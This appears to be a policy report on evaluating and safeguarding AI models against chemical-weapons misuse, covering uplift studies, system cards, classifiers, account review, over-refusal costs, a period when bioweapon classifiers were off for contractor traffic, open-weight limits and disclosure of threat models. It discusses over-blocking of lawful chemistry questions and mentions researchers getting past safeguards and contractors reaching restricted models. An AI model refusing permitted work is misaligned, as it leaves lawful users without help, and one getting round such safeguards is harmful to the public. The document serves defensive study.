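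Several things could explain the gap. The control group could find textbooks and scientific articles online, many of them also at expert level. Some participants may have received an excellent explanation but failed to understand it or use it in their plan. Others may have got good answers to easy questions but never asked about the part that was holding them back.

Experts gave 68% of the radiological material the same high rating, almost exactly the chemical figure, yet the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological plans. Because similar ratings can accompany different findings, a developer can't infer uplift from the quality of its model's answers. It can't rule out uplift because the answers are poor either, since a mediocre answer that reaches a confused person at the right moment might help more than a perfect one.

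### Watching people work in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five hands-on biology tasks over eight weeks. Researchers randomly gave some of them only the internet and others access to leading AI models without safety classifiers. Participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions and try each task as often as they liked.

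That is far more realistic than a day of writing, because participants could make mistakes, see the consequences and ask the model what had gone wrong. According to the summary by Gupta and colleagues, the models produced no significant uplift on the main measure but a modest benefit at intermediate steps.

By contrast, the same summary reports that *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found novices 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it on biological tasks done at a computer. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks and models, but it fits the idea that AI currently helps people more with knowledge than with practical skill. It also suggests that a written exercise could overstate what the same people would achieve in a laboratory.

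Chemistry doesn't seem to have an equivalent trial. The three laboratory studies listed by Gupta and colleagues are all in biology, and nobody appears to have published a chemical one since. Researchers could run one safely by choosing harmless tasks that demand similar skills, much as the biology trial used tasks that stood in for a longer workflow. It would be expensive, and it wouldn't measure the difficulty of obtaining materials and premises, because the organisers would provide both. But it would give the first direct evidence on whether AI can replace a chemist's tacit knowledge, because expert ratings only assess written plans.

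### What system cards say about chemistry

Companies usually publish their test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Three system cards from 2026 show that some companies disclose much less about chemistry than about biology.

For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic ran five automated biology evaluations, three on known weapons and two on novel ones. It did no dedicated red-teaming on chemical weapons and no studies with human participants on either subject. The system card's two-sentence section on chemical risk states that Anthropic monitors for chemical risks and maintains classifiers that block high-priority chemical weapons content with no dual use. The card also includes an organic chemistry test, but listed under the model's general scientific abilities.

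Anthropic justifies the lighter testing by saying that Opus 5 is no more capable than Mythos 5. It also treats Opus 5 as having reached CB-1, its threshold for known weapons, and applies the matching safeguards, though it doesn't claim to be sure the model has crossed that threshold. A chemical test would have changed little about those safeguards, so skipping it is easier to defend for CB-1.

The argument is weaker for CB-2. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 falls short of that threshold, but its main evidence that Opus 5 is less capable than Mythos 5 came from the protein-design project. A model that loses track of a long protein project may well do the same in chemistry, but the card reports no test of that, so the public has to accept the chemical half of the conclusion largely by analogy.

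Reflection AI reports more on chemistry, but still far less than on biology. It tested Beam's biological abilities with four exams and two multi-step computer tasks, checked how often the model refused dangerous biology requests, and ran a small trial with 20 people. Its only dedicated chemistry test was the WMDP exam. Reflection AI gives human experts' scores for all four biology exams, and Beam beats specialists on certain biology questions. Its 62.4% on the chemistry exam is compared only with random guessing and other models, so it is unclear whether a chemist would do better or worse.

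Reflection AI concluded that Beam's chemical knowledge "remains at the level of general, publicly available science". The WMDP score can't support that conclusion by itself, because the benchmark deliberately excludes more sensitive questions and so can't show whether Beam could answer them. The company also cites outside testing and the wide availability of comparable models, which are better reasons for its view that Beam adds little chemical risk.

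Human studies can also fail to measure uplift, as the 20-person biology trial did. Participants had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus in a laboratory. Ten used Beam and ten used another open model. Nobody worked without AI, so the trial could compare the two models but had no baseline for measuring uplift. Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero, which suggests that neither model gave much help to most of them. One participant earned about 85% of all the points in their group, so that group's average mostly reflects one person's score.

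*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes a more specific chemistry test. Experts collected images of chemical structures, some of them noisy, and wrote both safe and dangerous questions about each chemical. The model was supposed to answer the safe questions and refuse the dangerous ones. A written exam would miss one weakness this test checks, which is that a model might recognise a chemical's name but not its picture. However, the test measures whether the safeguards work, not how much a person would gain if they failed. To measure uplift, Amazon combined automated tests with independent human studies.

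### A standard for reporting the tests

Readers of these documents often can't tell how good a test was, because companies describe their methods differently and leave out different things. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a common checklist, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society.

Under the checklist, a company should report what threat a test relates to, how it was built and scored, which version of the model was used, and whether safeguards were active. It should also report how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's full ability, since a model with too little computing time may look weaker than it is. The company should give the results with some measure of uncertainty, compare them with human performance or explain why it can't, and say how it reached its conclusion. If a detail is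 too sensitive to publish, the company can show it to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report.

McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not of the test. A company could therefore meet every requirement by fully describing a poor test. The first version focuses on automated tests and gives only preliminary guidance for human uplift studies, so it suits WMDP better than it suits the Amazon study.

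*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025. According to Gupta and colleagues, none of them met the criteria. The reports predate the checklist, so the comparison is better evidence of what companies used to leave out than of how they respond when asked to include it.

The most useful question on the checklist may be which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability. A company that answers it before testing can't easily explain away a bad score later. Gupta and colleagues did this with their 10% rule, and readers can argue about whether 10% was the right figure. In its chemistry section, Reflection AI gives the number of questions and the exact scoring method, but no score that would have changed its conclusion, so readers can't tell whether Beam's 62.4% was well below the level that would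 have worried the company or close to it.

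## How a threat model becomes a safeguard

If a test shows that an AI model could help an attacker, the developer still has to change what the model does or who can use it before anyone is safer. The threat model guides that change by identifying which kinds of help the developer's rules should prohibit and its controls should block.

Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* describes how one company turns a threat model into safeguards. The company starts with a usage policy, then tests its models before and after release and tries to detect misuse. Finally, it takes enforcement measures that range from modifying prompts to blocking accounts.

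### What each layer receives and decides

Developers usually combine several controls, or layers, because each works from different evidence.

| Layer | What it receives | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | The threat model and the law | Which uses to allow, restrict or forbid |
| Refusal training | The conversation | Whether the model answers fully, partly or not at all |
| Classifiers | The request, the answer or both | Whether to block or flag the text |
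| Account review | Flags and the account's earlier activity | Whether to warn, restrict or ban the user |
| Exemptions | An organisation's application | Whether to lift some of the blocks |
| Escalation | The evidence from a review | Whether to tell the authorities or other companies |

The policy has to be specific enough for staff to train a model and build a classifier from it. "Don't help with chemical weapons" is too vague because it leaves open whether the model may explain the history of gas warfare or help an exporter fill in a licence form. The policy therefore needs to state what kinds of help are allowed at each stage of the threat chain.

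Developers then train the model to follow the policy. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), they show it examples of refusals and of helpful but harmless answers, and reward it for responses that people prefer. This training changes how the model responds without removing its dangerous knowledge, which is still there if the training fails.

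Developers can also try to remove the knowledge, either by filtering the training data or by making the model unlearn it afterwards. The Forum's main objection is that the knowledge is dual use. It was writing about biology, but the objection applies to chemistry too. A model that had never learned how chemicals poison people would be little use to a doctor treating a poisoning. It might also infer some of the missing facts from harmless material.

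A classifier typically scores how likely each text is to belong to a prohibited category, and the developer chooses the score at which the system acts. A lower cut-off catches more dangerous requests but also stops more harmless ones. Some classifiers run while the user waits, so they have to be fast. Anthropic also runs more powerful ones offline to look for attempts to defeat its safeguards. These run too late to block an answer, but they can show staff which weakness to fix. Outside researchers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, have got past Anthropic's safeguards in tests, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

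Reviewers can look at everything an account has done, which matters when no single request looks harmful. For this reason Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). This reduces privacy for customers, some of whom chose the service on the understanding that it would keep none of their data.

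Some users need answers that the classifiers would block. Anthropic vets their organisations by hand, checking whether each one is legitimate, whether it complies with company policy and how well it protects information. The last check matters because an exempt account would be valuable to a thief. Vetting an organisation doesn't reveal what each employee wants, though, so an exemption should cover only the work the organisation needs to do.

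When a review finds strong evidence, the company can pass it on. Anthropic did so in May 2026, after investigating a service that gave virologists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. It banned the accounts and told government authorities and the other AI companies affected, but the operator returned within days. A ban may therefore do little more than delay an operator until somebody with wider powers can act.

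Not every model gets every layer of protection. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, says that Claude Opus 4.6 had real-time classifiers, vetted exemptions, payments for people who reported weaknesses, and controls against theft. Claude Sonnet 4, which was noticeably weaker at biology and chemistry, had lighter protections, such as training to avoid harmful answers. Lighter protections are sensible as long as the weaker model can't help much. In one biological case, the classifiers on stronger models limited a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, whose help the company judged to be mostly clerical.

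Listing layers of safeguards doesn't show that they are good enough. Anthropic recommends judging safeguards by their results when a developer's model reaches CB-1, Anthropic's threshold for known weapons. The developer should be able to argue strongly that neither use of its products nor theft of its model will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

### Graded policies

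A graded policy increases the restrictions as requests become more specific and move further from lawful use. A simple version could have four levels:

| Kind of request | Default response |
|---|---|
| School and university chemistry, hazards, first aid, storage, law and history | Answer |
| Specialist questions with many lawful uses | Answer, unless the conversation or account gives cause for concern |
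| Detailed technical work on highly toxic chemicals | Answer only for vetted users |
| Help with weaponising a chemical, deceiving a supplier or harming someone | Refuse, with rare exceptions for people such as weapons inspectors |

Specificity alone is a poor guide to whether an AI should answer. A safety officer who asks for a solvent's legal exposure limit needs an exact number, and there is no reason to withhold it. A man who has just said he wants to poison his neighbour should get no help, even if his question is vague.

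The right level also depends on what the model can do. Anthropic's safeguards for its older models mainly targeted content that could help novices recreate known biological weapons. For recent models, most notably Claude Fable 5, it restricts a wide range of dual-use biology. Its restrictions on chemistry appear narrower, since the classifiers it described for Claude Opus 5 target content with no dual use. Narrower restrictions fit chemistry's lower potential for harm, but the other layers then have to deal with skilled people doing dual-use chemistry.

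Anthropic has published two cases that show how hard this is. Researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude for computational work on toxins, mostly with stated medical aims, and the biological classifier hardly interfered. Anthropic had designed it to keep known weapons away from novices, not to stop experts working on new compounds. Anthropic doesn't claim that these researchers meant harm.

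The company concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work. It now thinks trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. The argument seems to apply equally to chemistry, where the general purpose criterion also depends on intent. But such programmes favour people at well-known institutions, and a competent chemist at a five-person company may find it much harder to prove an equally good reason for asking.

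### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose users have 10 million conversations about chemistry, of which 100 are malicious. A classifier catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It produces 95 correct flags and about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. The numbers are invented, but any filter for something this rare has the same problem.

A laboratory test can easily hide the problem. If testers gave the same classifier equal numbers of malicious and harmless conversations, about 99.9% of its flags would be correct. That figure would be higher than in real use only because malicious conversations would be far more common in the test.

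| Version | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Catches every malicious conversation | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Makes a tenth as many false alarms | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Original plus a second check | 86 | 500 | 15% |

Cutting false alarms greatly increases the share of flags that are correct, while catching the last five malicious conversations barely changes it. The second check in the table, which could be a slower classifier that reads the whole conversation, keeps 90% of the correct flags and only 5% of the false ones. A much larger share of the remaining flags are then correct, but the check also discards nine or ten malicious conversations that the first classifier caught.

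People can then review the remaining flags. If each flag takes ten minutes to review, the original classifier creates about 1,680 hours of work, or most of a year for one person. The second check reduces this to about 98 hours. Without it, a small team might start approving or dismissing flags without reading them properly.

Very few of the classifier's flags are correct. As with the warning signs proposed for chemical design platforms, such a weak flag may justify withholding an answer but not calling the police. Withholding answers is easier to justify because it disrupts only one lawful conversation in 1,000.

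Account review also helps against people who keep trying. Suppose someone seeks the same harmful help in ten conversations, and the classifier has an independent 5% chance of missing each one. The chance that at least one gets through is about 40%. If reviewers close the account at the third flag, the chance falls to about 14%, provided the person doesn't open another account.

### What over-blocking costs

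False alarms affect some users more than others. Suppose 20,000 of the 10 million conversations come from people who work with toxic chemicals, and these conversations trigger half of the false alarms. The classifier would then wrongly flag a quarter of them, but a company that looked only at the overall rate of 0.1% would miss the problem.

A student who is refused usually looks in a textbook instead. That is a minor inconvenience, unless the student concludes that asking about hazards is suspicious and stops asking. In industry, a refusal can waste a chemist's afternoon or leave a worker guessing how to store something safely. If it happens often enough, the employer may switch to a model with weaker safeguards, and the first model's developer will have lost a lawful customer without making anyone safer.

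Emergency responders have the least time to spare. A fire crew at a chemical spill shouldn't depend on a chatbot, since official guides and poison centres are better sources. But some will try one anyway, and a refusal delays them by minutes. Their questions may also be worded much like malicious requests, because both concern what a toxic chemical does to people.

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that filters may block many legitimate scientific questions, but there are few public figures for chemistry. Anthropic reports very low rates of over-refusal, meaning refusals of harmless requests, for its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Those figures cover prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias, so a toxicologist can't use them to judge how often the models would refuse legitimate questions about chemicals. Amazon's test is more relevant because it pairs safe and dangerous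 questions about the same chemical. A developer could also report false alarms separately for students, industrial users and responders.

Developers can also reduce the harm from mistakes. A model can answer the safety part of a mixed question and decline the rest, and developers can let users appeal to a person who understands chemistry. Neither measure requires relaxing the rule against helping with weapons.

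### Eleven months without classifiers

A safeguard protects only the traffic it runs on. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its second Risk Report that its blocking biological classifiers hadn't run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. In that time, about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges.

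The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off the blocking and also stopped the system from recording flags, so reviewers received none. To them, this would have looked the same as a period without misuse. Developers can guard against such failures by regularly testing every route into their models with harmless requests that should trigger a flag, and checking that the flag arrives.

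Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. According to Anthropic, many of those vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB ...". Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations, not just rate a fixed set of answers.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything people had written on the platforms during those months for harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of potentially dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse.

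That is reassuring about biology, though it depends heavily on whether Sonnet 5 picked out the right transcripts. It is much weaker evidence about chemistry, because the search wasn't for chemical weapons.

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to rud.is, the reasoning is that meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated contact over weeks. Thezvi objects with the bottleneck argument that an attacker may be stuck on one problem, which a single exchange could solve. This makes short conversations less reassuring. Short conversations can also add up, and the figures work out at about 2,660 exchanges per person. The small number of suspicious transcripts is better evidence that the gap did little harm.

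Anthropic did change its risk estimate. In February it rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", without considering the feedback platforms. It now says the risk in February was low, and thezvi reports that its current rating is also low. These labels have no strict definition, as thezvi points out, so readers can't tell how big the change is.

Most press coverage focused on another rating in the same report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI (systems that pursue aims their developers don't want) from very low to low. The company raised it because of recent cybersecurity incidents, not the missing classifiers.

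The gap may matter most as evidence about other safeguards. Anthropic says it now sees an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It had already found one in April 2026, when, after an outside tip, it confirmed that a few contractors had gained access to models they weren't supposed to use. One was Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks with no blocking biological classifiers in place. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but its own monitoring hadn't flagged it.

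Outsiders have had little chance to check this account. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request an external review of the report but hadn't done so when the company published it. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Rivals may have just as many gaps, and it would be a pity if disclosing its own made Anthropic look worse than companies that never checked for them.

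### Why hosted safeguards don't carry over to open-weight models

Anthropic could switch its classifiers back on because the models ran on systems it controlled. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up that control. No classifier screens requests to a private copy unless the user installs one. The licence may still forbid weapons work, but the developer has no reliable way to notice a breach.

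Once users have a copy of a model's weights, only the safeguards built into the model remain, and these become less secure. The Frontier Model Forum warns that refusal training may be less robust in open-weight models because further training can undo it. Unlearning has a similar weakness. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data may last longer, since somebody would have to add the missing knowledge, but it can also remove knowledge that lawful scientists need.

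A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model can add its own classifiers and account checks. These may stop impulsive or careless users who choose the most convenient service, but they don't affect anyone who runs a private copy.

Open-weight developers need different evidence before release. A company that hosts its model can argue that classifiers and account review make a dangerous ability acceptable. An open-weight developer has to assume that some users will remove the safeguards, so it should test what the model can do without them.

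Open-weight models also limit what safeguards on hosted models can achieve. Suppose a hosted model would double an attacker's chance of success, while an open one would raise it by 80%. If the attacker would switch to the open model, blocking the hosted one completely would lower the chance only from 2 to 1.8 times its original level. The block would still help against people who don't know about the open model or can't run it, and it would help more if the open model were much weaker.

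The Forum expects this problem to grow as capable models become cheaper to build. One company's safeguards may become obsolete if other developers release equally capable models without any. The Forum considers measures outside the model especially important in that situation. For chemical threats, these include supplier checks and laboratory screening.

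## How much detail a threat model should publish

Supplier checks and laboratory screening depend on people outside AI companies, who can't act on a threat model they have never seen. But attackers can also read anything a company publishes. A threat model lists what attackers need and where they usually fail, so a very detailed one could help an attacker plan.

### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. His definition excludes false information, although that can also do harm.

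Nick Bostrom's "Information Hazards" distinguishes several ways information can create risk. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a well-prepared reader needs. Even learning that something is possible can encourage people to try it. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information already known.

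Removing technical details from a document reduces the data hazard but may leave the other two. "Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" (2022), for example, omits the operational details but still presents the idea of making a drug-discovery model favour toxicity.

Attention matters because an attacker has to work out which of countless ways to do harm would best serve their purpose. In Bostrom's example, public worry about viruses may suggest to an adversary that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemical weapons. By the same reasoning, Hersman and Nelson create some attention hazard when they call for more work on chemical and explosive attacks, though it is probably tiny because everybody already knows about bombs. A company would create a larger one by announcing that a little-known chemical worried it more than any other.

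None of this justifies secrecy by default. Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because the benefits of information can far outweigh the harm and ignorance has its own dangers. Clumsy secrecy can also backfire. His example is *Spycatcher*, a book he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### How public fragments add up

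A collection of facts can be more useful than the same facts scattered across many sources. This aggregation problem weakens the common defence that every fact in a disclosure was already public. Bostrom's typology has no separate entry for aggregation, but his point about the attacker's search helps to explain it.

An expert who publishes the correct facts for a task in the right order saves the reader the work of finding, checking and arranging them, even if every fact is already public. Suppose a task depends on five facts, all of them somewhere in 1,000 public documents. Reading every document at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours. If one in five published statements about each fact were wrong, a reader who couldn't tell which, and picked one statement about each fact at random, would get all five right only 33% of the time. The reader could also put the five facts in 120 different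 orders.

Most readers would do better than this, since common sense rules out many of the errors and most of the orders. A compilation is also little help to someone who understands the task but can't get the materials. Aggregation therefore matters most when the attacker's main obstacle is a lack of knowledge.

Threat models are especially prone to this problem because the experts who write them are supposed to select, check and organise the important facts. Even when every sentence cites a public source, the result can be something that no member of the public could have put together.

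The OPCW working group wants to turn declarations into searchable databases, which would help inspectors find inconsistencies but would also make a single theft more damaging. The group therefore specifies secure storage and a record of every change. It also describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards department keeps a similar system off external networks.

### Matching detail to the reader's job

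A company can publish some parts of a threat model, share others with a few people and restrict the rest to specialists. The best way to divide the material is by what each group has to decide.

A bank can describe its fraud controls in different levels of detail for different readers. Customers need to know that the bank checks unusual payments and may delay one, so they can allow extra time when buying a house. An outside auditor needs to know which kinds of fraud the bank tested for and how often the controls missed them. Only the fraud team needs the exact rules that trigger a check. If the bank published those rules, thieves could plan around them, and customers would be no better off.

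| Reader | What they decide | What they need from a threat model | What they need from the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Whether the policy makes sense | The stages, the broad kinds of attacker and the aims of the safeguards | A statement that the bank checks and may delay unusual payments |
| Vetted reviewers | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | The scope of the tests, the results and the standard for passing | The kinds of fraud tested and the error rates |
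| Cleared specialists | How to build and test a safeguard | The technical content relevant to their task | The exact rules and their known weaknesses |

Cleared specialists are people a government has approved to see sensitive information. Access should depend on a person's task, not their seniority. A chief executive can decide whether to release a model without reading its most sensitive test questions, while a junior engineer who builds the classifier may have to read some of them.

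The bank also has to think about aggregation. A customer may mention one payment limit in an online complaint, a help page may give the usual length of a delay, and a job advertisement may give the fraud team's working hours. An employee who put all three on one slide at a public conference would give thieves more information than any one of those sources.

### Three tests for a passage

Before publishing a detail, a writer can ask whether anyone needs it to make a decision about safeguards. An official deciding whether to fund supplier checks needs to know that many attackers try and fail to get materials, but not which ones.

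The writer should also ask whether the detail would settle a choice for an attacker. If there are ten ways to do something, explaining why nine of them fail settles the choice just as naming the best one does. Accounts of failed plots therefore need as much care as accounts of successful ones.

The last test is whether a more general statement would support the same conclusion. The bank could publish the amount above which it telephones customers about every first payment to a new recipient, or it could say only that it makes extra checks on some payments to new recipients. Customers would learn from either statement to allow more time, but a thief would learn how to avoid the call only from the first. Similarly, a teacher can explain the bottleneck argument in full with lettered stages and invented numbers.

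If a specialist needs a detail that would also help an attacker, the writer should move it to a restricted version instead of deleting it, because a safeguard built without it may fail. Deciding whether to publish the detail is hardest when the public needs it to judge a company's claim.

A passage can pass all three tests and still be a problem when combined with others. One report may describe a weakness without saying which stage it affects, and a later report may name the stage when the company announces a fix. Anthropic plans to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, in addition to system cards for new models, so this could easily happen by accident. The company should keep a record of what it has disclosed and check each new document against it.

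### Anthropic's rules on redaction

Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic aims to redact as little as possible from its Risk Reports. It lists legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as reasons for redaction, but allows for others. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly, but warns that the justification will often be very general.

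Disclosing each redaction lets readers know that something is missing, but it can also create a small attention hazard. Bostrom points out that an adversary may infer that a concealed idea is valuable. An attacker who saw a black bar in a sentence about one stage would know where to look. Anthropic could reduce this risk by disclosing only which sections contain redactions, although readers would then know less about what they were missing.

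The policy also provides for outside review. Reviewers would see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, though Anthropic may divide the sections among reviewers with different expertise. They would judge whether the redactions were justified and fairly balanced the company's interests with the public's, and whether the missing material affected any disagreement with the company. Anthropic would ask them to publish their comments within 30 days. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them.

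These are good rules, but Anthropic has to apply them only when a report both covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and leaves so much out of its public version that readers can't meaningfully assess the conclusions. If a model reached CB-1 or CB-2 without crossing the research threshold, Anthropic could redact most of the chemical evidence without having to commission a review.

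The first condition is a poor fit for chemical risks. Details about weapons are among the most likely to need redaction for public safety, so outside review would be especially valuable. Anthropic says it is working towards regular reviews, and the Trust can ask for one at any time, but neither makes review mandatory. In the meantime, at least 200 employees see the unredacted report and can object if the public version is misleading. These employees know the company well but depend on it for their pay.

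### NIST's two lists

NIST gives more specific advice in its draft guidance on misuse. For chemical and biological risks, it lists information that may be useful to publish:

- the general framework for building threat scenarios
- broad categories of attacker
- the abilities that analysts consider, such as scientific expertise and access to materials
- the factors that decide which scenarios come first
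- the general method for estimating risk
- how the company chose and organised its expert panels

A second list covers information that may be appropriate to share only with a limited group. It includes detailed scenarios, risk estimates for specific scenarios, new routes to harm that analysts discover, and details of how someone could acquire or use a weapon. NIST tells companies to decide case by case and suggests that they consult the government about sensitive findings.

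The second list handles aggregation better than the main text does, because it covers the specific steps of an attack whether or not each step is already public. In a footnote, NIST gives classified or highly sensitive information that "is not widely known" as an example of what not to share widely. A company might conclude from this that it can publish anything widely known.

The list also includes information about specific pathogens but has no matching entry for chemicals. A chemical's name alone may not be sensitive, since the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules name many. Singling out one of these chemicals as unusually useful to an attacker carries more risk.

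Withholding risk estimates keeps outsiders from checking the claims they most want to check, but publishing a ranking of scenarios by danger would also show attackers which one to choose. A single rating for all chemical and biological weapons, like the one Anthropic publishes, avoids giving attackers that ranking but leaves readers with much less to examine.

The comment period for this draft ran until March 15, 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

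### What the OPCW and journals publish

The OPCW working group keeps its public report general. The report's four categories of warning sign describe behaviour, such as unusual patterns of requests, without giving example requests. The group also says that AI could help the OPCW find gaps in the treaty's schedules, but it does not name any chemical or route that the schedules miss.

This passes the three tests fairly well. Governments learn why the work deserves money, while an attacker learns only that the lists are incomplete, which anyone could infer from the general purpose criterion. If the OPCW finds a particular gap, publishing it before governments have closed it would be much harder to justify.

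Scientific journals face similar decisions. The working group reports that in 2025 the US National Academies convened editors, professional societies and others to discuss how to publish computer modelling of biological agents, including which safeguards to apply at publication. Editors are well placed to question a single paper, but they are less likely to notice when three papers in different journals, each harmless alone, are dangerous in combination.

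### Exchanges between companies and governments

NIST proposes that government bodies supply threat profiles to the companies. Anthropic plans to share information in the other direction for models that reach CB-2, telling policymakers about the most worrying routes to harm and recommending ways to detect and respond to them early.

Hersman and Nelson argued in February 2026 that such exchanges were still inadequate, partly because governments do not fully understand what AI can do.

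The proposed partnership between companies and governments would help, but mainly within one country or among close allies, because governments don't usually share classified information more widely. An American chemist with a clearance may be able to brief an American company but not a Chinese one, even if both release equally capable models. Experts from many member states can attend any workshops the OPCW holds on warning signs, but some governments may withhold their best information for that reason.

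### What withholding detail costs

Hersman and Nelson describe a briefing that shows how little the public can learn from a general account. In 2023, Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, brought a sealed container of test tubes to a government building beside the White House. The tubes held ingredients that he said could cause a deadly pandemic if someone put them together properly, and he said a chatbot had given him the recipe.

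Hersman and Nelson are right not to identify the ingredients. But without knowing the ingredients, a reader can't tell whether the recipe would have worked or whether a search engine would also have supplied it. Officials with the right specialists could have checked, while everyone else has to decide how far to trust Casagrande.

An unchecked claim that a model is safe is still evidence, but it is weaker than a checked one. Suppose half of a group of AI models are dangerous, and companies declare 90% of the harmless ones safe. If nobody can check the claims and companies also declare 50% of the dangerous models safe, only 64% of the models declared safe are harmless. If outside checks cut the share of dangerous models that pass as safe from 50% to 10%, that figure rises to 90%.

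People who control secrets may also have their own reasons for keeping them. Bostrom cites an essay by Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets brings status and power, so insiders tend to see publication as a threat to national security. An AI company also has a commercial motive, and could cite public safety to hide a bad test result. A reader who saw only the redaction couldn't tell whether safety was the real reason.

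Vague categories also give poor guidance to the people who build safeguards. Two engineers might each write a different filter for "unusual query patterns", one of the OPCW's suggested signs. One might flag anybody who asks many questions in an hour, which would catch a hard-working student, while the other might flag anybody whose questions don't fit their stated profession, which would catch a novelist. Neither engineer could learn from the phrase alone which pattern separates attackers from everyone else.

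Large companies can hire specialists to fill in what the public documents omit, but small developers may be unable to. NIST acknowledges that some of the relevant information is closely guarded and that developers may lack access to the necessary expertise. Secrecy could therefore mean that the companies with the fewest specialists have the weakest safeguards. If one of those companies publishes its model's weights, attackers anywhere can exploit the weak safeguards.

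### Partial remedies

Vetted review is the most direct answer to unchecked claims, because someone outside the company sees the evidence. It works only if the reviewers are independent and competent, and few people understand both chemical weapons and AI testing. Anthropic's main requirement for reviewers is experience with tests for dangerous AI abilities, so a reviewer could meet it without knowing much chemistry.

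Review also leaves the public relying on somebody's word. A reviewer may say that a redacted passage is central to a disagreement with the company but be unable to explain why. Readers can then choose between the two opinions only by reputation. That is still better than hearing only from the company, especially if several reviewers independently reach the same view.

A company could also publish its test method but withhold the questions. NIST advises companies to document each test in enough detail for someone to reproduce it, and to include a representative subset of the data. For chemical weapons, a company could replace that subset with harmless questions of similar difficulty. Outsiders could then run the procedure themselves and look for scoring mistakes.

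A company that withholds its test questions could still prove that it hadn't swapped them after seeing the results. Before the test, it would publish a digital fingerprint of the questions, a short code that would almost certainly change if anybody altered a word. A reviewer could later check the code against the real questions, but this wouldn't show whether the questions were any good.

Summary statistics reveal less than individual results, and the OPCW working group suggests using them for trade data. Reports could give the total quantity of Schedule 2 chemicals traded in a year but keep confidential how much of each chemical a particular country produces. But if only two countries make a chemical, either can subtract its own output from a published production total to find the other's.

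In AI testing, the more common problem is that a summary hides too much. If a company reports that experts found 5% of a model's answers dangerous, readers can't tell whether those answers were scattered across the threat chain or all concerned the stage where attackers usually fail. Breaking the figure down by stage would show this, but would also show attackers where the model is most useful. The breakdown is therefore better shared only with vetted reviewers, who can say publicly whether the overall figure is misleading.

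A company can sometimes publish the details later. NIST recommends that developers publish a policy on how researchers should report a model's flaws to the company and to the public. It also tells testers to consider how quickly a developer could fix a flaw once people know about it. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its biological classifiers four months after it had ended, when attackers could no longer exploit it. Delay works less well for open-weight models, because a flaw in downloaded copies may never go away.
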